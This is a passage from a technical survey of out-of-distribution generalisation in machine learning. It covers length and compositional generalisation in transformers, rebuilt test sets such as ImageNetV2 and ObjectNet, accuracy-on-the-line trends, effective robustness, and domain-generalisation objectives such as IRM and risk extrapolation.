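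Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the clearest evidence of another cause in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained a transformer on parity using 30-bit strings that each contained 10 to 20 ones. No test string was longer, so no position was new. The model was always right on strings with 10 to 20 ones but, on average, no better than chance on strings with other numbers of ones. Anil and colleagues infer that it had counted the ones and learned a separate answer for each count, a method that doesn't work for counts that never occurred in training.

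He and Wu propose one explanation for both failures. They call a quantity a coordinate if it takes new values as inputs get longer, as a position or a count does. If a network's answers depend on a coordinate, its training does not determine those answers for values it has not seen, as with quus. A network can instead rely only on coincidences, meaning whether two things are the same. The answer is yes or no at any length, so longer inputs add no new values.

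Their example is a machine that reverses strings. It adds one to a counter for each symbol it reads and subtracts one for each symbol it writes, and at each step it looks up what it read when the counter last had its current value. The counter's value grows, but the machine's decisions depend only on whether two counter values match. The machine can be in only eight situations, all of which occur in strings of length 2.

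Making pretrained language models larger did not solve the problem. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity, using strings of 10 to 21 bits (their appendix gives 3 to 20), and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. Size made little difference. On short programs that pass true-or-false values between variables, accuracy also fell rapidly beyond the training lengths at every size.

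Scratchpads, where the model writes out intermediate steps, helped on longer problems when worked examples were put in the prompt, but not when the model was fine-tuned on them. Anil and colleagues gave LaMDA, a 128-billion-parameter model, a few short worked examples in its prompt. Without further training, it could often follow up to 20 coin flips, a version of parity in plain English. But LaMDA had learned from a large body of general text, and no one can rule out that the text included long chains of similar steps. The test therefore lacks the main advantage of synthetic tasks, which is knowing what the model was trained on.

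### How errors accumulate

A model can have the right rule and still fail on long inputs. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right, and one that is 99.9% accurate has about a 90% chance.

| Accuracy per step | 40 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
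|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

The calculation also helps distinguish a model that applies the right rule unreliably from one that has learned the wrong rule. A model that gets 99% of 40-step problems right should get about 97.5% of 100-step problems right if its error rate per step stays constant. A much lower figure means that the steps have become less accurate on longer inputs. Anil and colleagues measured both patterns on a coin-flip task. The error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step when the model was fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt. Without those examples, it jumped as soon as the input was longer than in training, and the model got even the early steps wrong, although short problems contain the same steps.

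In the addition experiments of Zhou and colleagues, 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums corresponds to about 99.98% accuracy per digit. Over 90% of the wrong answers to these sums had a single wrong digit, excluding two runs that failed almost completely. This pattern is consistent with occasional errors in a mostly correct procedure.

Scoring only the final answer can hide errors in the intermediate steps, because they may cancel. In parity, a second error undoes the first. With an error rate e per step, the final answer after n steps is right with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ). For e = 1% and 100 steps, this is 57%, but only 37% of attempts contain no errors.

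### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training in stages can help a model solve longer problems without changing its design. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two million sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums one digit longer, and they trained it further on those answers as if they were correct. After repeated rounds of this, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums. A similar model, which began with strings of up to 10 digits, copied and reversed strings of over 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

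By then the model had trained on sums of nearly every length up to 100 digits, although the human-supplied answers stopped at 16. The experiment shows that a model can extrapolate one digit at a time accurately enough to train on its own answers. If the answers aren't accurate enough, mistakes enter the training data and compound. This happened with multiplication and with finding paths through mazes until Lee and colleagues removed answers that had an implausible length or on which several models disagreed.

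Other methods build more of the task into the input. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 10 numbers of 10 digits each, and they generalised to sums of up to 30 numbers of 30 digits each. It combined a scratchpad with position coupling, which gives matching codes to symbols that belong together. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained transformers with a scratchpad to compute the parity of strings of 10 to 40 bits, and tested them on strings of up to 200 bits. It used its own version of position coupling, and simpler alternatives did much worse on longer strings.

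The longest extrapolations come from systems with a purpose-built memory. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), a controller with 4,335 parameters learned from inputs of at most 5 symbols and then reached the 500-symbol limit on all 10 of its tasks, five of which used programs absent from training. One of these runs required 15,316,822 correct actions in a row. To have even a 50% chance of completing it, a controller would need an error rate below about one in 22 million actions. The controller had an unbounded external memory, and its training supervised its actions in detail, not just its final answers.

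A counting machine by He and Wu reversed a string of a million symbols without error after training on strings of at most five. They built the memory by hand, trained only the part that controls it, and enlarged the memory after training. The machine's counter is a set of rings that turn together. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions have 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 combinations, one for each moment. Past that limit, the combinations repeat and the machine cannot distinguish moments that share one. The theory predicts 75% accuracy on random bits at twice the limit, since the first half of the answer is right and the other half is a guess. He and Wu report that accuracy falls along the predicted curve. On the tasks of Delétang and colleagues, with training strings of up to 40 symbols, the machine solved five that no LSTM or transformer had solved. Delétang and colleagues' ordinary transformer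 reversed 40 symbols perfectly and was at chance by 50.

The best results since 2025 confirm that networks can learn a rule from short examples and apply it almost without limit when the designers supply a memory that suits the rule. There is less evidence that general-purpose transformers reliably find such rules. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found two algorithms in models that all sorted lists of familiar lengths perfectly, but only one of the algorithms worked on longer lists. Small choices in training also still matter. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, severely harmed performance on longer additions at a rate of 20%. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that dropout can help substantially when applied in a different place.

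More data or larger models do not ensure generalisation to longer or larger inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that the scaling laws that predict a language model's average error do not predict its performance on longer inputs. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained models on full solutions to puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Success depended heavily on the structure of the puzzle rather than on the size of the model.

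A model that succeeds at longer lengths may still not follow the intended steps. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. In some tasks, the models answered longer problems correctly although the correct intermediate results were hardly detectable inside them until the last few steps. In modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a value called the modulus, one of the designs extrapolated for every composite modulus tested but for only one prime, 11. Someone who had tested only composite moduli would have overestimated what it had learned.

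### New combinations of familiar parts

A second kind of test combines familiar parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known example, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network must translate a command such as "jump twice and walk left" into the actions "jump, jump, turn left, walk". On a random split of the commands, their networks were 99.8% correct.

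In another experiment, every command that combined "jump" with another word was removed from the training set. The set still included many examples of "jump" by itself, along with "walk twice", "run left" and the other combinations for the remaining verbs. Anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the held-out commands right. When "turn left" was held out in the same way, accuracy was about 90%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in "walk left" and many other training commands, so the network had been trained on it in combination with other actions.

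Later benchmarks moved closer to natural language. In COGS (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The test includes new combinations, for example a noun used as an object that appeared only as a subject in training. Transformers and LSTMs scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the new combinations. In CFQ, published the same year by Daniel Keysers and colleagues, a model translates questions about films into database queries. Its splits keep the frequency of single elements nearly equal in training and test data while making their combinations as different as possible. Accuracy fell from over 95% on a random split to below 20% on these splits. CFQ meets the distance check unusually well because Keysers and colleagues calculated the difference between the two sets from the questions and queries, before testing any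 model.

In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's COGS score from 35% to 81% with ordinary adjustments, such as scaling the inputs differently, using relative positions and training for longer. Earlier researchers had stopped training when accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, although accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Much of the reported gap between the two was therefore due to poor tuning. On the test of longer SCAN commands, they reached 100%, but they trained on commands of up to 26 actions instead of the original 22.

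A model could also reach the new COGS score while failing completely at one kind of composition. Of the 21 types of new sentence in COGS, 18 put a familiar word in a new role and only 3 have a new structure, such as deeper nesting. The types are equally common, so a model that failed on every new structure could still score 86%.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer on a long series of small exercises. In each one, invented words have new meanings, and the network is given a few examples and must interpret new combinations of the words. The trained network interpreted new words about as well as people did on the same task, and its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%.

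One objection is that the exercises teach the skill that the test measures. The network has never seen these word meanings, but it has combined new words in similar ways thousands of times, so another exercise of this kind is close to in-distribution. I think the objection is right about novelty, but the results still support Lake and Baroni's narrower claim that a standard network can learn the skill from practice, without built-in symbols for the rules. The network's failures also support the view that the skill comes from practice, because it got every longer SCAN command and every new COGS structure wrong, and the exercises had not given it practice in either.

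*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tests whether scale alone would produce the same skill. The study varied the amount of image data separately from the number of concepts and the share of combinations that the data covered. A greater variety of combinations, rather than more data by itself, drove success on new combinations, because it pushed models towards representations where each concept makes its own additive contribution.

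A small calculation shows why such a representation needs few examples. With 10 shapes and 10 colours there are 100 combinations. If each shape and each colour adds a fixed amount to every number in the representation, 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 well-chosen combinations determine all the others. If the contributions don't add up, none of the remaining 81 follows from them. Uselis and colleagues also tested DINO and CLIP, two models pretrained on very large image collections, and found performance above chance but far from perfect. For those two models, the exposure check is open again, since their pretraining images may include some of the combinations. (Combining skills in large language models is a separate matter, treated with the tests of those models.)

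### New values of a familiar property

A third kind of test requires the model to predict a value outside the training range, such as a larger size or a position further to the right. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used four collections of images with known factors, such as size, colour and position: simple shapes, coloured objects in a room, objects on a robot's finger, and computer-generated faces. The models had to recover these factors from the image. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including networks pretrained on ImageNet.

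Training used about 30% of the images. The test images contained combinations absent from training in one split, values between the training values in another, and values above a cutoff in a third. Accuracy was lower on all three than on a random split of the same size. The room scenes were a partial exception, since models did fairly well on new combinations and intermediate values and failed mainly above the cutoff.

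For test values past the cutoff, Schott and colleagues divided the prediction's distance from the training mean by the true value's distance from it. Suppose the training sizes run from 1 to 4, with a mean of 2.5, and the test object has size 6. A model that predicts 3.5 gets a ratio of (3.5 − 2.5) / (6 − 2.5), or about 0.29. The ratio was below 1 in nearly all cases, meaning the predictions were closer to the training mean than the true values were.

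A ratio below 1 does not by itself show that a prediction is within the training range. An answer of 5 would have a ratio of 0.71, although it lies beyond every training value. The paper's summary, that models tend to predict values within the observed range, therefore relies on the wider pattern of results. The models did not continue the trend, and they made similar errors. On the three collections without faces, their predictions for the new values correlated positively with one another and negatively with the truth. The pull towards the mean resembles the drift to a constant that Kang and colleagues found, rather than the straight-line continuation that Xu and colleagues found, because a larger object does not mean larger pixel values.

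Performance fell mainly on the factor that had changed. When only size was new, models still predicted position and colour nearly as well as on a random split, though with more variation. Schott and colleagues also replaced the image with the true factors, in scrambled order and with some signs reversed, and the model then generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. The difficulty was therefore in extracting the factors from pixels, which none of the 17 approaches had learned to do beyond the training range.

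### From written rules to natural data

In the room scenes, the floor, walls and object are always in nearly the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot. In the photographs of the robot, the network first has to find the finger, and performance on new combinations and values was much worse. Success on images like the room scenes may depend on this regularity, which ordinary photographs lack.

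In nearly all these experiments the rule also stays fixed. Addition works the same way at 100 digits as at 10, so the tests measure performance under covariate shift but not under concept shift.

The methods that extrapolate furthest also use the experimenter's knowledge of the rule. Position coupling requires someone to decide which symbols belong together, and *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* states that the method applies only to tasks with a well-defined structure. Nobody knows which parts of a chest X-ray should be grouped in the way that matching digits are.

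Failures on synthetic tasks do not necessarily carry over either. A network trained only on SCAN has learned from far less varied language than one pretrained on ordinary text, which combines thousands of verbs with "twice". Testing the pretrained network makes the result more relevant to practice, but the experimenter no longer knows what the training data contained.

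## New test sets for familiar benchmarks

No written rule gives the correct label for every photograph, however different it is from the training data, but researchers can collect and label new photographs and run existing models on them. They have done this most thoroughly for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

By 2019 both collections had been standard tests for almost ten years, and researchers had tuned many generations of models on the same test images. The published scores might therefore have reflected this tuning more than any ability to recognise objects, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

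### The same recipe, lower scores

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original instructions as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection the original came from, and matched the keywords in each class. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, replaced the original student labellers. The resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and showed them in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The final set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

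*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an early version for CIFAR-10, found accuracy drops of 4 to 10 percentage points. With more models, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
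| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Adaptive overfitting is also an unlikely cause, because each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test images, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on new images. Recht and colleagues caution that these gains do not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images equally.

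They suspected the choice of images instead, and made two more versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates as ImageNetV2. The three versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. ImageNetV2 matches the selection frequencies of the original images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. On a version made from images that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower. On a version made from the ten most-picked images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher. They had removed wrongly labelled images from all three versions by hand, so choosing different correctly labelled images changed average accuracy by about 14 points. That is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and models of similar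 accuracy.

### How noise made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that ten workers per image were too few to measure selection frequency accurately enough for this comparison. Suppose eight of ten workers pick a photograph from the raw Flickr pool. Most photographs in that pool are poor examples of their class, so the score is probably too high by chance. An ImageNet photograph with the same score probably has a higher true selection frequency, because annotators had already filtered that collection. Matching images by their measured scores therefore pairs harder Flickr images with easier ImageNet ones.

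Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model in which the new test set's selection frequencies are a mixture of ImageNet's and the raw pool's. With n workers per image, ImageNet's share of the mixture is n/(n + α + β), where α and β describe the raw pool. If α and β are both 2, as in their illustration, ImageNet's share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

They then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Reweighting the new images to match these better measurements cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Noise remains even with 40 workers, and a standard correction for it reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A fuller statistical model gave the headline figure of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

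The exact figure depends on the method, but selection accounts for at least half of the drop in all three estimates. In the raw data of Recht and colleagues, using five workers per image instead of ten widened the gap from 12 points to 14, as expected under this explanation. The correction also lowers the slope of the ImageNet trend from 1.13 to 1.01. This makes the evidence against overfitting weaker than it first looked, but a slope of 1 still means that later models kept their gains. The models still misclassify the ImageNetV2 photographs more often than the original ones, mainly because the new photographs are less clear examples of their classes. The correction does not cover CIFAR-10.1.

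### Changing the pictures on purpose

ImageNetV2 was meant to match ImageNet, whereas Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* (2019) to differ from it in specific ways. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly drawn instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom, while ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright against typical backgrounds. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

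Accuracy on these 113 classes was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues supply no training set and forbid tuning models on the images. They also put a one-pixel red border around each picture to help people find copies in other datasets. This addresses sample contamination, but it cannot prevent domain contamination from training on other photographs of household objects at odd angles.

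The random instructions break the usual links between an object and its surroundings, but ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in other ways. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) pointed out that ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, while most ImageNet pictures show one. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and ran models on the boxes alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Overall accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results, and 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on full pictures, but a large gap with ImageNet remained. Borji also found many images that are hard for people, so the original drop of 40 to 45 points overstates the effect of viewpoint, rotation and background.

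### A line through many models

Later studies found the regular pattern in the new ImageNet scores across many more models and datasets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For models with ordinary training, ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. Accuracy on the original test set closely predicted accuracy on two rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 (R² above 0.99 for both) and on satellite images from later years (R² = 0.98).

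Here ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy precisely, even though OOD accuracy was often far lower. The divergence bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply this relationship, because it allows almost any OOD accuracy when the domains are far apart.

These fits use transformed axes because a straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. For example, the CIFAR-10 line of Recht and colleagues, fitted to raw percentages, is new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7, which predicts a score of −56% for a model that guesses at random among the ten classes. Taori and colleagues transform accuracy, p, with the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Miller and colleagues use the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Both stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99%,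 which halves the errors, is a much larger step on the axis than going from 50% to 51%.

Recht and colleagues show how a straight line could arise on the probit scale. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). The probit of this accuracy is linear in skill on every test set, so the probits for any two test sets also lie on a line. They offer this only as an illustration. It assumes one number sums up a model's ability, which fails if some models recognise objects and others recognise backgrounds.

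### Calculating effective robustness

Because OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, a method can improve the first simply by improving the second. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit the trend only to models that had no special robustness training.

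As an invented example, suppose the trend has a slope of 1 and an offset of −ln 2 on the logit scale, so the odds of a correct answer halve on the new data. A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, and the trend predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy, on the new data.

| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Prediction from trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 85% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.0 |
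| Same model after robustness training | 80% | 72.0% | 66.7% | +5.3 |
| Larger model | 90% | 80.0% | 81.8% | −1.8 |

The larger model is the most accurate on the new data but has the lowest effective robustness. The robustness training gave the model high effective robustness but slightly lowered its accuracy on both tests. To identify such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, which here is 72.0 − 73.9 = −1.9 points.

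Real models can also have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to its input. When Taori and colleagues tested models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points for models of the ResNet-50 design.

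Most of the 86 models with robustness training had no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. On new datasets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the trend and networks trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it, but a network trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.2 points below it.

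For a pretrained model, a positive value means that the model does better on the OOD test than its ID accuracy predicts, but it doesn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar data. The trend comes from models trained only on the ID data, while a pretrained model has learned from other images that may resemble the OOD test.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no precise trend between ID accuracy and accuracy on new data in Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than chance, and 95% on the new slides. The variation remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs.

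How researchers choose the test images can also change the shape of the trend. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this network on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, ImageNet-A accuracy rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

A close fit over a wide range of accuracies is of little help in comparing models with nearly equal scores. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. Within their groups of designs, ID accuracy varied by only 1.39 points on average, while OOD accuracy varied by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.85 on some shifts. They conclude that ID accuracy is not a very good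 guide to OOD accuracy. The narrow range of ID scores probably explains part of this, because any correlation weakens when one of the two quantities barely varies. The models also took their weights from three large shared networks, so they don't amount to 3,000 independent results. Still, for someone choosing between two models with almost the same ID accuracy, the finding is more relevant than a fit across models with accuracies from 21% to 83%.

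The relation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can even be negative. Damien Teney and colleagues reported such cases on several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), and argued that earlier studies could miss them by comparing too narrow a selection of models. In such cases, choosing a model by its ID accuracy means discarding the models that perform best on the new data.

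Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, deliberately produced a negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label, after making the labels wrong with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. With clean labels, the relation was positive despite the spurious clue. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels.

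Their explanation is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the task, and such features may change in a new setting. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, if the classifier had put an input in the positive class, the shift moves it out of that class with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. For example, suppose the classifier weights these features equally, its margins are negligible, and the shift moves each feature in the harmful direction by a fifth of its standard deviation. The probability is then at least 63% with 50 irrelevant features and 98% with 200. More training data can make this worse, because at a constant noise rate there are more wrong labels to memorise. The experiment shows that the reversal is possible, but its noise rate of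 one half is extreme, so it doesn't show how common the reversal is.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, concludes that a benchmark testing reliance on spurious clues should not show a strong positive line between ID and OOD accuracy. Relying on such a clue raises ID accuracy but lowers OOD accuracy if the clue becomes misleading. The background rule from the NICO example and a model that recognises animals, for instance, could have the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy, and no rising line would fit both. Many popular benchmarks do show a strong positive line, so good results on them may not show whether a model has stopped using spurious clues.

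The argument seems right about what a benchmark has to contain, but a rising line is weaker evidence about what the benchmark lacks. Models that all rely on a clue to about the same extent can fall on a rising line even when the clue no longer works. ObjectNet, for example, has random backgrounds by design, and its line is still nearly straight. To tell whether a benchmark lacks such a clue or the models rely on it about equally, researchers would need to include models known to differ in how much they use it.

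### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line for a new domain requires labelled data from that domain, which is often impractical to obtain. Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled data instead. Average thresholded confidence, by Saurabh Garg and colleagues, starts from a model's ID accuracy. If that accuracy is 90%, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of ID examples exceed, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of new examples above the same level. *Agreement-on-the-Line* measures how often pairs of models make the same prediction. Where OOD accuracy follows a line against ID accuracy, agreement follows one with nearly the same slope and offset. Researchers can therefore fit the line without labels from the new domain and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

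Both methods can fail when models share a mistake. Several models that had all learned the NICO background rule would agree on the test pictures and could be just as confident there as in training, so the estimates would be far too high. Ben-David and colleagues' example of odd and even points showed that no method based on unlabelled inputs can rule this out without a further assumption.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, use no data from the new domain. They measure how far apart a model's outputs are for pairs of images that should get similar predictions, such as consecutive chest X-rays of one patient, and for random pairs. The score is 1 minus the average squared distance for the similar pairs divided by that for the random pairs, so it is high when outputs change little within a patient but a lot between patients. It ranks models but does not estimate their accuracy.

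For 44 chest X-ray models, the rank correlation between this score and performance was 0.84 to 0.86 on three outside collections and 0.31 on a fourth, which covers only pneumonia. The average over the four was 0.72, compared with 0.38 for thresholded confidence and 0.32 for agreement. Calculating the score for pneumonia alone raised the fourth correlation to 0.66. But the models' in-distribution results predicted performance on the first three collections about as well as the score did. The evidence is better for ImageNet. Across 27 models, the score's correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.98, and it was still 0.94 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy.

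### What needs an intervention

A line fitted to many existing models can be used to predict the performance of another model of the same kind. It does not show how changing the training data or test images would affect performance, because the models differ in many ways at once. Measuring that effect requires changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, and tested them on a rebuilt version called CIFAR-10.2. More images from the same source raised OOD accuracy by the amount predicted from the gain in ID accuracy, so the models stayed on the existing line relating the two.

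They also tested an explanation for one of the exceptions. When they added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit was poor, with an R² of 0.44. Their theory, which treats each class as a normal distribution, predicts a line if the shift leaves the correlations between pixels unchanged. So they added noise with the same correlations as the images, and R² rose to 0.93.

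The comparison by Taori and colleagues does not isolate the effect of larger and more varied training sets, because their models also differ in design and training method. The network trained on 300 million images showed no gain in robustness. Later researchers ran controlled experiments on CLIP, the best-known exception to the trend. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues varied the possible causes separately and found that CLIP's more diverse training data were the main source of its robustness. Others removed selected images from the training data and retrained models on the rest.

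## Comparisons of training methods across domains

To compare training methods fairly, researchers keep the data and the network the same and change only what the training optimises. They train on all but one of several domains and test on the one left out, then repeat this for each domain. With the PACS dataset, for example, a network might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. In this task, called domain generalisation, training must not use any data from the test domain, even unlabelled data.

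The baseline is empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss over all examples. It ignores which domain each example came from. Specialised methods use that information, on the assumption that whatever differs between the training domains may differ again in a new one.

### Three alternatives to pooled training

Write R_e for a model's risk in domain e, which is its average loss there. For m training domains of equal size, the objectives are:

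Ordinary training: minimise R₁ + … + R_m.

Worst-group optimisation (group DRO): minimise the largest of R₁, …, R_m.

Risk extrapolation (V-REx): minimise R₁ + … + R_m + β·Var(R₁, …, R_m).

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation Φ and a classifier w applied to it. It minimises R₁ + … + R_m, the sum of the risks in the m training domains, while requiring w to be the best classifier for Φ in every domain.

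Suppose model A has risks of 0.2 and 0.4 in two training domains, and model B has a risk of 0.32 in both. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the risks, so it selects A, whose total is 0.60 compared with 0.64 for B. Worst-group optimisation minimises the largest risk, so it selects B. Risk extrapolation minimises the sum of the risks plus their variance multiplied by a penalty weight β. A's risks are each 0.1 from their mean, so their variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and with β = 10 the objective is 0.60 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.70. B's risks have no variance, so its objective is 0.64 and risk extrapolation also selects B.

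With a large penalty, risk extrapolation can even select a model that is worse in every training domain. Model C, with risks of 0.2 and 0.3, beats B in both domains, but risk extrapolation still selects B if β is above 56. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, defend this by arguing that unequal risks reveal a dependence on something that changes between domains, and that the next change may be larger. If the change from the first domain to the second raised A's risk from 0.2 to 0.4, another change of the same kind and size would raise it to 0.6, while B's risk would stay at 0.32. They acknowledge that the penalty cannot distinguish a misleading clue from a domain with noisier labels. If noisier labels cause the difference in risk, the penalty may make predictions equally bad everywhere.

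Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced invariant risk minimisation in 2019, using Colored MNIST as their example. The method requires a model to use features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, a digit's shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training relies on colour because it is the better predictor in both training domains. The constraint excludes colour because a classifier that sees only colour should be 90% confident in one training domain and 80% in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. It allows shape, which is equally reliable in both. Enforcing the constraint exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the usual implementation replaces it with a penalty.

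### DomainBed and the strength of the baseline

By 2020 there were dozens of such methods, tested with different networks and datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO but not risk extrapolation. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as a penalty weight. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

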